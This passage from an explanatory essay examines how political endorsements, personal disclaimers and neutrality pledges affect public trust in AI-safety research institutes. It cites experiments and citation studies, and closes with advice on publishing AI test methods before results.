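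Endorsing candidates in both parties might show that an institute cares about AI policy rather than party, but the experiments tested only one endorsement at a time. If the losses in the park rangers' experiment added up, a group that endorsed both Biden and Trump would lose 3.0 points of trust on a 1-to-6 scale among firm liberals and 1.4 points among firm conservatives.

If a group endorsed both a Democrat and a Republican, the losses of trust probably would not simply add together, because the second endorsement is evidence against the party loyalty that people inferred from the first. But this helps only with people who hear about both. A Republican who sees only the group's advertisement for the Democrat has no reason to be reassured. Some voters will also object to any endorsement, and a second would give them another reason to object.

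A researcher can also speak personally, with a disclaimer that the views are not the employer's. The scientists in the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues spoke only for themselves and still lost credibility, so speaking personally does not protect the speaker's credibility. The experiment did not measure whether speaking personally protects the employer. As with journals and academies, a disclaimer is less convincing from a director than from a junior researcher, and even less convincing when many colleagues support the same party.

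Promises of neutrality have had disappointing results in experiments. The fictional economists' society gained no clear trust by making one. Clark and colleagues also told some respondents that a real organization had taken steps to keep its members' shared politics out of its work, but this largely failed to make people see it as less political. The experimenters suspect that an institution may find it hard to shed a political reputation. An institute is therefore safer avoiding an endorsement than hoping to repair the damage afterwards with a new policy.

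Some indirect evidence supports making results easy to check. Kim and colleagues found that policy documents citing scientific research were less confined to one ideological camp than those that cited none. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked for scientific papers that sources on both sides had cited. Only 6.7% of the papers qualified, compared with the 14.1% expected if politics played no part. Those papers were more influential in science than the rest, tended to be older, and were less often preprints, which authors release before peer review. Both studies are correlational, so they don't show that careful publication causes politicians to trust a result.

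This is awkward for AI safety because computer science papers were cited by both sides at only 20 to 25% of the expected rate, among the lowest of any field. A test of a new AI model can also be out of date before a journal has reviewed it. An institute that can't wait for peer review can still publish its test methods before it has results, and let government staff run the tests themselves.
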